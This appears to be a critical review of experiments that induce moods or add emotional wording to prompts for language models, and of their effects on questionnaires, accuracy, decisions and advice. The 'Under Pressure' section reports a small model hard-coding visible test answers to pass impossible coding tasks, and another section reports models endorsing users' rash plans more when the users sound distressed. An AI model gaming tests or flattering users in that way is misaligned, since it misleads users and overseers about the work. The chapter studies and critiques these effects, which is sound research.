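Mood induction procedures are easy to adapt for language models because most consist largely of words. Two early studies set the pattern, one by Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues and the other by Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues. Several researchers worked on both.

### Anxious texts and a trait questionnaire

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues tested only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the first version of their paper, *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023). The social-bias experiment with six models appears in a 2024 revision.

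Their questionnaire was the State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic Anxiety (STICSA). Its 21 items cover worried thoughts ("I feel agonized over my problems") and bodily symptoms ("My heart beats fast"). They used the trait version, which asks how often each statement is true in general (*Dimensions of Anxiety, Age, and Gender*). Answers range from 1 ("almost never") to 4 ("almost always"). They gave GPT-3.5 each item in a separate prompt and asked it to answer as honestly as possible.

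A model may favour an answer because of its position in the list, so the researchers presented every item with the four answers in all 24 possible orders. They also reworded every item, in case GPT-3.5 had learned typical answers to the published questionnaire during training. When they split the orders at random into two sets, the item averages from the two sets correlated at 0.81. The correlation between original and reworded items was lower, at 0.52, but both wordings gave the same average score of 2.20, compared with 1.98 in a sample of 300 people.

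In the revision, the researchers applied these checks to twelve models, and only six answered consistently. A higher score from the other six after an anxious text would have meant little, because reordering or rewording the questions could also have changed their scores. This filter is less circular than dropping volunteers whose mood did not change, because a model passes by answering consistently, whether or not it reacts as expected.

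Consistent answers show that a questionnaire is *reliable*, but not that it is *valid*, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes research on personality questionnaires in which models' answers formed arbitrary groups that did not match the traits found in people. The STICSA has an obvious validity problem when given to a model, because it includes the item "My heart beats fast" and a model has no heart.

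For the induction, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. GPT-3.5 wrote three texts of each kind. The researchers then placed each text and the request that produced it before each questionnaire item. The average score was 2.53 after the anxious texts, 2.03 after the neutral ones and 1.77 after the happy ones.

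Average reported anxiety was 2.20 without any text, so plain facts lowered it by 0.17. That drop is about a third of the difference between the anxious and neutral conditions. As with the Lund team's neutral film clip, comparison with the supposedly neutral material overstates the effect of the emotional material.

The differences between conditions are highly significant, but the tests treat about 12,000 answers as separate observations. All of the answers came from one model that had read one of a handful of texts, and the questions were the same ones reordered and reworded. Sinclair and colleagues' objection to counting a roomful of volunteers as separate cases applies here too. The answers show that GPT-3.5 responded consistently to these texts, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to other anxious texts.

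### How the revision changed the result

In the first version, GPT-3.5 gave more biased answers after anxious texts than after neutral ones (a regression coefficient of 0.35), and slightly more biased answers after happy texts (0.12). Coda-Forno and colleagues advised users to describe problems as factually and neutrally as possible, but acknowledged that asking a model for a fact might itself help on tasks that require knowledge.

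The revision undermined that advice, because neutral facts raised bias about as much as anxious texts did. The new title also made a weaker claim, that inducing anxiety "can induce bias". It no longer mentioned exploration, which in the first version referred to a slot-machine game.

The case for an effect of emotion on bias therefore rests mainly on the *dose relation*, the finding that more anxious texts go with more bias. In the first version, GPT-3.5 wrote 30 texts at ten strengths, from very happy to very anxious. The intended strength correlated at 0.78 with the questionnaire score and at 0.35 with bias, so it accounted for about 12% of the variation in bias between texts. If each of the 30 texts counts once, the correlation with bias is not quite significant by the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.06). The published value of p = 0.006 was presumably calculated from more data points than there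 were texts. In the revision, the dose relation was small.

The graded texts also differ in subject. Eight of the ten texts about something that makes the writer "very anxious" are about public speaking, compared with two of the ten for "a little anxious". Texts about being judged by an audience might steer a model towards social judgements regardless of how much anxiety they express. To separate intensity from subject, researchers would have to describe the same situation in mild and severe versions.

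### Trauma narratives for GPT-4

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) used the state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI), which is better suited to measuring a temporary change. GPT-4 rated statements such as "I am tense" and "I am worried" from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much so"), and the researchers summed the ratings.

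In people, STAI totals of 20 to 37 count as no or low anxiety, 38 to 44 as moderate and 45 to 80 as high. The researchers took these bands from a study of patients receiving injections in the eye. *Dimensionality and Measurement Invariance of the State-Trait Inventory* recounts psychologists' criticisms that the STAI does not separate anxiety well from depression and leaves out bodily symptoms. Leaving out bodily symptoms is arguably an advantage with a model, which has no body.

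The narratives were first-person accounts of about 300 words. Ben-Zion and colleagues based them on a description of a traumatic military experience that is used to train psychologists and psychiatrists. GPT-4 drafted the variations, and two of the researchers edited them to match in style and length. The average scores were:

| Text before the questionnaire | Average STAI state score |
|---|---|
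| None | 30.8 |
| Car accident | 61.6 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 |
| Ambush | 65.0 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 |
| Military experience | 77.2 |

Scores averaged 67.8 across the five narratives and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the narrative. A neutral text about parliaments with two chambers produced lower scores than any of the narratives, so length alone does not explain the increase. The military narrative brought GPT-4 close to the maximum of 80, with an average of 3.86 out of 4 per item. A more distressing text could hardly have raised the score further, so the scale has limited ability to distinguish between severe narratives.

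The researchers sent GPT-4 each of the 20 items in a separate prompt that began with the whole narrative. The prompts did not include its earlier answers, so those could not affect later ones. A human volunteer, by contrast, answers the twentieth item after thinking about the other 19, and some minutes after the story has ended.

The increase also cannot be converted into a standardised effect size that is comparable with the human ones. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores without a narrative gives:

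(67.8 − 30.8) / 3.96 ≈ 9.3

That is seven times the average of 1.32 for human inductions, but the two numbers measure different things. In human studies, the standard deviation mostly reflects differences between people. Here it reflects differences between five runs of one model, with the answers shuffled. The researchers had set the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks each next word, to zero. If they had also kept the answers in a fixed order, the standard deviation would have been close to zero and the effect size almost unlimited. A human effect size also assumes a population, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* points out that researchers have not settled whether to treat a model as an individual or a population.

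Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the scores. They tested only one version of GPT-4, between November 2023 and March 2024, and did not measure whether its behaviour on other tasks changed.

### Which prompt corresponds to which procedure?

The nearest equivalent of the Velten procedure is a set of first-person statements about anxiety, such as Coda-Forno and colleagues' graded texts. Velten's volunteers worked through sentences that went from neutral to extreme, whereas each model received a text of one strength. The trauma narratives are closer to mood induction by film or story, because they describe events that happen to someone else.

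Other researchers ask a model to imagine a scene. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models write a short scene that would cause happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. Before the model played a gambling game, they inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's own statement. They intended this framing to make the model treat the scene as its current state, and to prevent replies such as "I do not have emotions". The framing serves roughly the same purpose as Velten's instruction to feel the mood, and it raises the same suspicion that the subject is only going along with a request.

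Criticism corresponds to *failure feedback*, in which experimenters tell volunteers they did badly on a test, often after giving them unsolvable problems. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) likewise gave models impossible number puzzles, sometimes claiming that someone had verified a solution, and rejected every answer with remarks such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the average rating rose from 1.5 on the first reply to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations showed strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

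Some studies use the human procedures almost unchanged. Magdalena Wekenborg, a biopsychologist at Dresden University of Technology, led one that TU Dresden (2026) announced in June. In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), she says her team used standard laboratory procedures and then asked the models to rate their sadness, happiness or disgust from one to ten. A sadness prompt raised ratings of sadness but not of disgust or anger. This is better evidence than a rise on a single anxiety scale, which could also reflect a general shift towards negative answers.

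Prompts that express the user's emotion are a different manipulation, though researchers often discuss them with the others. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) puts an emotional first-person sentence before exam questions, as if an angry or delighted user were asking. The human equivalent would be an upset examiner handing out a test. Candidates might become upset themselves, or feel sorry for the examiner and work more carefully. A model could likewise change its answers to take account of the user without entering anything like a mood itself.

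| Human procedure | Nearest prompt | Whose feelings the text expresses | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velten procedure | First-person texts of graded strength (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | The model's, as written | Each text has one strength, with no gradual build-up |
| Film or story | Trauma narrative (Ben-Zion and colleagues) | A narrator's | The story is still present during the questionnaire |
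| Imagination or autobiographical recall | Scene written by the model (Ho and colleagues) | The model's, as written | The model has no past events to draw on |
| Failure feedback | Repeated rejection of answers (Soligo and colleagues) | None, or the user's annoyance | The model can reread all its failed attempts |
| No standard equivalent | Emotional remark before a task (*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*) | The user's | **Different manipulation:** it tells the model about another person |

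Prompts in the second and last rows can be hard to tell apart. In a prompt, a first-person account of an ambush could be a story or a user's description of their own trauma. A model that treats it as the user's trauma may answer the questionnaire in a tone that suits a distressed user. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by stating who the narrator is.

### The text stays

A film used to induce a mood ends before the questionnaire begins, so it can affect the answers only through what the viewer retains from it. A language model usually still has the induction text in its context when it answers. Ho and colleagues kept the imagined scene in context for all 100 rounds of their game. The closest human parallel is the sad music in the food-craving experiment, which also continued into the next task and might have affected it directly.

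Text can change what a model does without anything like an emotion. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that had written a faulty command for a software tool and could then see it and the error message. On 19% of items they wrote exactly the same command again, which they had never done before the failure was in the context. Most of the effect came from having the command in the context, regardless of what the message after it said.

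Behaviour also tends to persist within a conversation. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports how often models repeat behaviours such as refusing a request or stating something false. If each reply were independent of the one before, the chance of repeating a behaviour and the chance of continuing not to show it would add up to 1. They added up to 1.31 on average, so if the two chances were equal, each would be about 66%. A model may therefore write a second gloomy reply partly because it is continuing from the first.

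Soligo and colleagues tested how much this matters for Gemma. When they replaced the rejections with neutral remarks such as "Continue" or "Okay", frustration stayed at about 1.7, so being stuck on a puzzle for many turns was not enough to raise it. When they kept the rejections but hid the model's own earlier answers, frustration rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. By the fifth turn, about 14% of these replies showed strong negative emotion, compared with about 80% when the model could see the full conversation. Rejection started the frustration, and the model's own frustrated replies greatly amplified it. People also dwell on their failures, but they can't reread a word-for-word transcript of them before every new attempt.

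The passage of time has no direct equivalent in a prompt either. Human moods fade over minutes even if little happens, but a model's context does not change during a pause, so an experimenter can only test whether the effect weakens by adding more text. Wekenborg told Nautilus that the induced negative state lasted through several cognitive tests, but the team did not yet know how much text it takes to make the effect fade.

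*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise a user's emotion from the internal activity of two small models while the models wrote a reply. The signal weakened over the next 400 or so word fragments, and faded faster when the user was happy than when the user was upset. Moods also fade, but this signal was a trace of the user's emotion, which a model needs in order to choose a suitable tone.

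### An invented past and a clean start

Autobiographical recall works with people because the events happened to them. When Coda-Forno and colleagues asked a model for something that causes anxiety, the replies described job interviews, sleepless nights and sweating palms. One included a claim to have given "a few presentations in the past". The model had never given a presentation and had made up a plausible human memory. Walsh's worry about belief, which recall normally avoids, therefore applies here too.

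In exchange, researchers gain some control, because they can give any number of models the same invented sad memory, which they can't do with human volunteers. In the revision, Coda-Forno and colleagues gave all the models texts that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written, so differences between models could not come from each model writing about something different.

A new conversation also starts without the induced state, as long as the software keeps no notes from earlier chats. Researchers can therefore test the same model after a sad text, a happy text and no text, in any order, without one test affecting the next. They can also take the "before" measurement in a separate conversation, which avoids the hint that Orne saw in repeated tests.

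After showing people a film, researchers can test whether its effect lasts once the film has ended. They can't do this with a model if they delete both the emotional story and everything written in response to it, because nothing is left in the context to produce an effect. If they delete only the story and keep the model's later replies, any effect may come from the wording of those replies. Ho and colleagues propose removing or weakening the emotional material partway through a game to find out which parts of the context influence later choices.

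### One model in several roles

In a human study, the experimenter chooses the film, the volunteer watches it, and the volunteer's report is separate evidence of whether the film worked. A single model can fill all these roles. In the first version of Coda-Forno and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 wrote the anxious texts, received them and answered the questionnaire. GPT-4 did the same in Ben-Zion and colleagues' study, apart from the human editing, and also wrote the neutral text about parliaments.

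The overlap is most troublesome in Ho and colleagues' check of their scenes. They asked each of six models to rate the emotion in a scene it had just written, from -1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant) and from 0 (calm) to 1 (highly activated). Most ratings fell roughly where expected, although two small models, Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, did not clearly separate anger from sadness. Ho and colleagues treat good separation as a sign that the induction worked. But a model that can write an angry scene on request can presumably also recognise one, just as a screenwriter can say that a scene is sad without being sad. The ratings show that the models understood the scenes, which is necessary for an induction to work, but not that the induction worked.

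Using a different model as the rater removes part of the problem, because that model has no earlier answers of its own to stay consistent with. Soligo and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rescore 260 of the replies that Claude Sonnet 4 had rated. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.79, and 78% were within one point of each other. However, an outside rater can only judge how much frustration a reply expresses.

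## Does emotional prompting change performance and decisions?

Emotional text in a prompt rarely changes how many questions a language model answers correctly. It has larger effects on advice and moral ratings, but in those experiments the emotional words often also give the model relevant information about the case.

### EmotionPrompt and the 115% gain

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds one of 11 sentences to an ordinary request. Some, such as "This is very important to my career", raise the stakes for the user, and others urge the model to believe in its abilities, so the added sentences resemble a pep talk more than a mood induction.

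Li and colleagues tried the sentences on 45 tasks with six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of fairly easy tasks, and 115% on harder tasks from BIG-Bench. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is equivalent to random guessing and 100 to a human expert. The six models averaged 10.16 with ordinary prompts and 10.61 with an emotional sentence, across all 11 sentences.

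That is a gain of about 4%. The published averages yield 115% only with the best-performing sentences, which raised the score to 11.92, a gain of 17%. The calculation also has to include a set of prompts that software had written automatically. Those prompts worked so badly that the models scored 2.39, and the best emotional sentences raised this to 7.47, a gain of 213%:

(17% + 213%) / 2 = 115%

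The same method reproduces the 8% for Instruction Induction. On BIG-Bench, the automatic prompts with the best emotional sentences still did worse than the ordinary prompts with no emotional sentences.

Picking the best sentence after seeing the results also creates apparent gains by chance. If none of the 11 sentences had any effect, and each score varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still score about 3.2 points above the average. On Instruction Induction, with no worked examples in the prompts, the models scored 51.65 with ordinary prompts, 51.98 with the average sentence and 55.24 with the best.

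Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, criticised this focus on the best sentence. They tested six models on 750 hand-checked questions, adding a randomly chosen emotional sentence to each. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the problem. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not significant.

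GPT-3.5, which Li and colleagues had also tested, did not improve significantly either, so the use of newer models may not fully explain the different results. The test could still have missed moderate effects in single models, since even Llama 3-8B's gain of 8.7 percentage points on one set of 150 questions was not significant. Li and colleagues also had 106 people judge GPT-4's longer written answers and reported an average improvement of 10.9%, which a test of right and wrong answers cannot confirm or refute.

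### Larger tests of accuracy

Small tests of rude prompting can easily mislead. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote 50 questions in five tones and found that ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, a difference of two answers. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested three other models on a much larger set of questions and found that they tended to do slightly worse with very rude prompts. Most of the differences were not significant, and the exceptions were in humanities subjects such as philosophy and professional law.

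In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran a much larger test of 28,000 trials on five leading models of 2026. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and compared positive, negative and neutral versions of the same questions. Positive wording should lower accuracy if praise makes models too eager to agree, and negative wording should lower it if threats act like stress. Accuracy after positive and negative wording differed by 0.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval -0.34 to 0.42).

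The models scored 1.3 to 1.4 points lower with both kinds of emotional wording than with neutral wording, but the difference was no longer significant once Joshi and colleagues corrected for testing several hypotheses. They then added irrelevant text without emotion, and the results suggested that the emotional sentences may just distract the models. The models answered 88.9% of the neutral questions correctly, so their scores had much more room to fall than to rise.

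*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* covers more emotions and more kinds of question. GPT-4o wrote sentences of five to eight words expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, and the researchers put one before each question. A question about saving for a holiday might follow "I feel like crying over this mess." Three models (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2) answered questions from six benchmarks covering school mathematics, medicine, general reasoning, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations.

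Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. They varied most on the social questions, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. To test whether the emotional sentences had been too weak, the researchers put "I am sad", "I am very sad" or "I am extremely sad" before medical questions, and did the same for the other emotions. Stronger wording produced at most a mild decline in accuracy. Four graduate students also wrote emotional sentences for 250 of the medical questions, 219 of which the researchers could score. Qwen3-14B did about as well with the students' sentences as with GPT-4o's.

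On the mathematics problems, adding an emotional sentence before, within or after the question never changed a model's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Paraphrasing the question in emotional language lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, with the largest drops in the surprise condition. The researchers did not include an unemotional paraphrase, so accuracy may have fallen because the paraphrases made the mathematics less clear, rather than because of the emotion.

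Emotions could help with some questions and hurt with others even if their average effect is near zero. To test this, the researchers trained a small program to choose one of the six emotions for each question. On five benchmarks, its choices did at least as well as using a single emotion for every question did on average, and often better. They conclude that emotional wording carries a weak but usable signal. However, a program that chose among six unemotional sentences might do just as well, because any change of wording can change a model's answer.

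### An imagined scene before a gambling game

Mood has little chance to affect performance on exam questions, because each has a fixed answer and the model gets no feedback. Psychologists often study mood and decisions with the *Iowa Gambling Task*, in which players have to learn from wins and losses. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and chooses 100 times from four decks of cards. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50. But A and B carry larger penalties, so a player who keeps choosing them loses money overall. Penalties are frequent but smaller in A and C, and rare but larger in B and D, which makes the bad decks harder to spot. The score is the number of choices from C and D minus the number from A and B.

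Ho and colleagues modelled their experiment on one by De Vries, Holland and Witteman (2008). They report that in the earlier experiment, people in a happy mood improved sharply early in the game, while people in a sad mood improved more gradually. Happy people are thought to follow their gut feelings, and sad people to deliberate.

Ho and colleagues gave the game to four small models, usually with treasure chests instead of decks. In the emotional conditions, the conversation began with the question "How are you feeling right now?" and the imagined scene as the model's answer. One angry scene described a friend losing a job to someone who had never contributed anything. Each model played in three set-ups: with a list of past results, with brief reasoning before each choice, or with strategy notes that it kept revising. Each combination had 18 runs.

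Emotion made no reliable difference on average. Ho and colleagues compared anger with the neutral condition on four outcomes in each of the 12 combinations of model and set-up. Two of the 48 tests were significant, close to the 2.4 expected by chance if anger had no effect.

However, these tests were not very sensitive. The set-up with notes on strategy came closest to the pace at which people learn, but anger would have had to change three or four of every 20 choices there for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the effect. In five of the 12 combinations, even the neutral runs chose the bad decks at least as often as the good ones over the first 40 rounds. We can learn little about whether anger disturbs learning from a model that isn't learning the game.

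Ho and colleagues then looked for effects in particular circumstances. With notes on strategy, GPT-oss-20b recovered less well from a bad start after an angry scene than in the neutral condition. With the list of past results, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier after an angry scene (p = 0.0003), which would remain significant after correction for testing all 12 combinations. In the same set-up, however, GPT-oss-20b settled later after an angry scene. Neither model's change in exploration consistently improved or worsened its scores.

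The effects of anger are also hard to interpret because the neutral runs contained no scene. An equally long story about an ordinary day might also have made Qwen2.5-7B settle earlier, just as Coda-Forno and colleagues' factual texts raised social bias about as much as their anxious ones. These tests also do not directly contradict De Vries and colleagues, who compared happy people with sad people, because most of the tests on models compared anger with no induction.

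The lack of an average effect could also mean that the induction failed. The manipulation check cannot rule this out, because its prompt was about the emotion expressed in the text, "not your own emotion". Three human readers correctly named the emotion in 73, 76 and 79 of 80 scenes, which confirms only that the emotions in the scenes were clear.

### Pressure or permission?

Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, reports much larger differences between emotional messages. Usman gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, four programming tasks with rules that make them impossible, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed time. An honest reply would admit this. A dishonest one would write in the answers to the visible tests, so that the program passes them without solving the general problem. After the model's first attempt, it received one of eight messages, each in 20 conversations:

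| Message | What it says about the task | Honesty words | Shortcut words | Passed all visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | The rule cannot be satisfied; give a truthful answer | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Curiosity | The task is impossible; explain why | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement | Honesty is the right move | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Shame | Others solved similar problems | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Approval | Senior leaders will judge the result | 0 | 0 | 10 |
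| Threat | Failure ends the project; **only visible tests count** | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Urgency | Users are suffering; **make it work on the visible inputs** | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Pressure | **A narrow shortcut is acceptable** | 0 | 11 | 8 |

All three messages that led to shortcut words told the model to aim for the visible tests or inputs, or said that only these counted. The shame and approval messages applied social pressure without giving such permission, and neither led to any shortcut words. Usman likewise concludes that explicit permission is a stronger trigger than stress.

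The scoring exaggerates the contrast. Usman counted words automatically, and the word lists overlap with the prompts. The list of shortcut words includes "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which are in the pressure message, and the honesty list includes "cannot" and "general case", which are in the calm message. A model could therefore score as dishonest or honest by repeating phrases from its prompt.

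Test results avoid this problem, but they also vary with what the messages say. The model passed all the visible tests in at most one conversation after the calm and curious messages, which say that the task can't be done, and in five to ten after the others. Many of the programs that passed these tests also passed hidden tests, which suggests that the model had ignored the rule and solved the problem normally. Clear cheating, in which a program passed every visible test but not every hidden one, occurred three times after the pressure message and never after the calm one. With 20 conversations per message, that difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.23).

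In a separate comparison, the slightly larger Qwen 3.5 2B used honesty words in 15 of 20 conversations after the calm message and in 2 after the pressure message. The contrast appears in both models, but both received the same two messages. Separating the effect of emotion from the effect of permission would require a calm message that allows the shortcut and an anxious one that forbids it.

Usman also measured how far the smaller model's internal activity at the end of each reply differed from its activity after the calm message. Urgency produced the largest difference (41.0) but few shortcut words, while pressure produced the smallest difference (24.1) and by far the most shortcut words. The differences all peaked in the last of the model's 24 processing layers, just before it chooses the next word, so they may reflect the wording of the replies more than a state that shaped them. Usman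 then added the pattern for pressure to both models' activity as they chose between an honest answer and a shortcut. The larger model's probability of choosing the shortcut rose from 51.8% to 58.7%, but the smaller model's fell from 15.8% to 11.8%. The test had only four questions, so neither change is strong evidence.

### Advice to distressed users

The largest effect across several leading models is on the advice they give. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, simulated users who wanted a model's approval for a rash decision. One user, a 29-year-old office worker with about 500 followers, a side income of $75 a month and enough savings for six months, wanted to quit and become a writer. The others wanted to borrow money to expand a new online shop, or to emigrate without a concrete plan.

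The user presented the facts in a single message, over several unemotional messages, or over the same number of messages with expressions of distress. Comparing the last two conditions holds conversation length constant. On a 0–100 scale of support for the decision, replies averaged 12.2 after the single message, 18.6 after the unemotional conversation and 31.5 after the distressed one.

Five of the six models gave significantly more support to distressed users. The increase was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (22.6 points), compared with 13.2 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave slightly less support (a non-significant drop of 3.1 points) and tended to treat distress as a reason for caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the original scoring and was also one of the models tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 found almost the same average increase when it rescored all 324 conversations. Two human coders ranked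 a sample of the replies similarly, although their scores were about 24 points higher.

A reply's score can rise without its advice getting worse. One of the scale's eight equally weighted items is supportive tone, so a reply could gain up to 12.5 points by becoming kinder without changing its recommendation. The average increase was 12.9 points. Three other items measure praise, encouragement and optimism, so some of the increase may reflect comfort rather than approval of the plan.

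Shin and colleagues kept the finances and plans identical, but the would-be writer's distress is also relevant to the decision. The writer described burnout and said "I can only breathe when I write", which strengthens the case for leaving a job. A human adviser who felt no distress might also take that into account. The models may still have given it too much weight, since $75 a month isn't enough to live on, even for someone who is burned out.

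### Moral judgements about emotional people

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) has the same problem. Saim and Jiang added emotions to short descriptions of behaviour. In one, a person buys a puppy from a breeder instead of a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the main set of 4,678 disputed cases, positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings changed much less, rising by 0.12 with positive emotions and falling by 0.24 with negative ones. Gemini 3 Flash gave slightly lower ratings with both kinds of emotion.

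The models were clearly responding to the emotions, because joyful and fearful versions moved the rating in opposite directions. Adding words of any kind might change a rating, but that alone would not explain the opposite effects. However, the emotions belonged to the person whose behaviour was being judged, so this does not show that a mood affected the models' judgement. Remorse raised acceptability although it is a negative emotion, which makes sense if a model treats regret as a mitigating circumstance.

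In a second set, Saim and Jiang used groups of similar claims, such as expecting a partner to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary or because one has cheated. Adding a negative emotion made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the groups, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1.

Saim and Jiang say that people do not show the same systematic shifts, but they asked only four people to rate 100 cases, and the four differed too much to establish how people in general respond. On average, they found behaviour slightly more acceptable after both positive and negative emotions, but for negative emotions their individual averages ranged from 0.26 points lower to 0.85 points higher.

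### Which effects recur?

The most consistent finding is that emotional prompting has no useful effect on accuracy. Researchers have found this with encouragement, threats and expressions of the user's feelings, on several kinds of exam question, and in models from GPT-3.5 to the leading models of 2026. Results sometimes differ for individual models and subjects, but no emotion consistently helps or harms accuracy.

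The intensity of the emotion also seems to matter little for accuracy. For *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 17 remarks of varying strength that expressed joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, and had GPT-4o mini write another 415. The remarks changed that model's accuracy by at most 2.2%. Its accuracy without any remark varied more than that between comparisons, from 89% to 93%, which weakens the evidence for the paper's conclusion that positive emotions make answers more accurate.

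Effects on agreeableness are larger, but their direction varies. Distress made most of the models that Shin and colleagues tested more supportive, whereas insecurity made GPT-4o mini more critical in a study by Patel and colleagues. Patel and colleagues had the model comment on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without an emotional remark, and then pick the more positive of its two comments. When the model had written the remarks itself, it picked the comment that followed an insecure remark in only 22% to 27% of comparisons, and the one that followed an encouraging remark in 61% to 73%. When people had written the encouraging remarks, it picked the comment that followed one in only 39% to 53%.

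Larger models are not consistently less sensitive either. The strongest models in Saim and Jiang's study changed their moral ratings least, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most capable models Shin and colleagues tested, had the largest increase in support. The increase in support for distressed users is the best candidate for a real effect on decisions because it appeared in five models and all three scenarios. But all the distressed messages came from one research team, and no condition had a user mention burnout calmly and factually.

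## Do models act emotional because the prompt suggests it?

Most experiments on emotional prompting put a distressing situation and emotional words into the same text, so they can't show which of the two a model responds to. An experiment posted online on 7 July 2026 kept the situation fixed and varied whether and how the model learned that someone might be upset. Its author is almost certainly Mike Pinkowish, because the post mentions an earlier experiment on whether models favour the companies that made them, which matches the one Pinkowish described in *LLMs Play Favorites*.

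### An uncooperative user

The experimenter gave 18 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI the role of a data scientist at a fictional lumber company. The model had to deliver a sales report by 5 pm, and the system prompt warned that failure would count as unsatisfactory performance. Only the user had the sales figures. The user followed a fixed script, whatever the model wrote: putting the report off all day, announcing at 4:45 that it would not get done, and handing over the figures only after several more refusals. The 5,120 conversations fell into four conditions:

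- *No name.* The model learned neither the user's name nor anything about being upset.
- *Instruction.* The system prompt gave the name Mike and added, "If you are upset at the user, call them Michael". If the model was happy with the user, it was to write Mikey.
- *Tool.* The system prompt asked the model only to address the user by name. A software tool supplied the name, along with the remark that people call this user Michael when they are upset with him.
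- *Story.* The system prompt again asked only for the name. Early in the conversation, the user told an anecdote about getting into trouble and hearing "Michael" instead of "Mike".

Without a name, every model stayed friendly or neutral throughout the day of obstruction. With the instruction, the tone clearly changed, most in Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro told the user that it was "incredibly upset" and begged for the data. The Gemini models always used the upset name and started early. Anthropic's models nearly always used it, but only once the user was close to a final refusal. OpenAI's newer models rarely used it. In the tool condition, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models generally kept to "Mike" and stayed calm. Across all the models, the story changed the tone most, although GPT-5.5 never used the upset name in that condition.

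Counting names is a poor measure of tone because the instruction specifies which name to use, so the experimenter built a tone classifier. A program replaced every name with the same placeholder and converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A simple statistical model then learned to distinguish messages that had contained the upset name from those that had contained the default one. To check the classifier, the experimenter rated 150 messages by hand without seeing the names. Given one message rated upset and one rated neutral, the classifier scored the upset one higher 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the name alone gave 77%. The classifier did almost as well when it compared only messages from the same point in the script, so it was not just detecting how late in the day each message was sent.

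About a third of the messages that used the upset name sounded neutral to the experimenter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote "Michael" in messages that were firm but not angry. The models sometimes followed the naming rule without sounding upset, so the change in tone is more than a by-product of the name. However, the only rater was the person who designed the experiment, which weakens this check.

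### Is it the word?

The experimenter concluded that models barely react to how a user treats them but strongly take up the emotional frame the user brings to the conversation. This is too broad, because the word "upset" was also in the context in the tool condition, and two of the three model families ignored it. The instruction presupposes that the model can be upset with the user and tells it how to show this, while the tool's remark only reports what other people do. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, permission to be upset seems to have mattered more than the presence of the word.

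The conversations without a name are also an imperfect baseline. They left out the user's name and the request to use it in every message, as well as the word "upset", and using a name could by itself make a reply sound sterner. The calm replies in the tool condition suggest that using a name was not enough to change the tone of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A better control would give the models an unemotional naming rule, such as calling the user Michael when the deadline is at risk.

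The experimenter's most important caveat is that an anecdote about getting into trouble is itself emotional, so the story condition added emotional content as well as a different source for the name. Its stronger effect may mean that emotional content works better than a dry rule, not that stories work better than instructions. To separate these explanations, the user would have to state the naming rule in a plain message without an anecdote. The experiment also used only one role, situation and script. The classifier measures how upset a message sounds, and the experimenter acknowledges that it cannot distinguish a model that is performing from one in some upset-like state.

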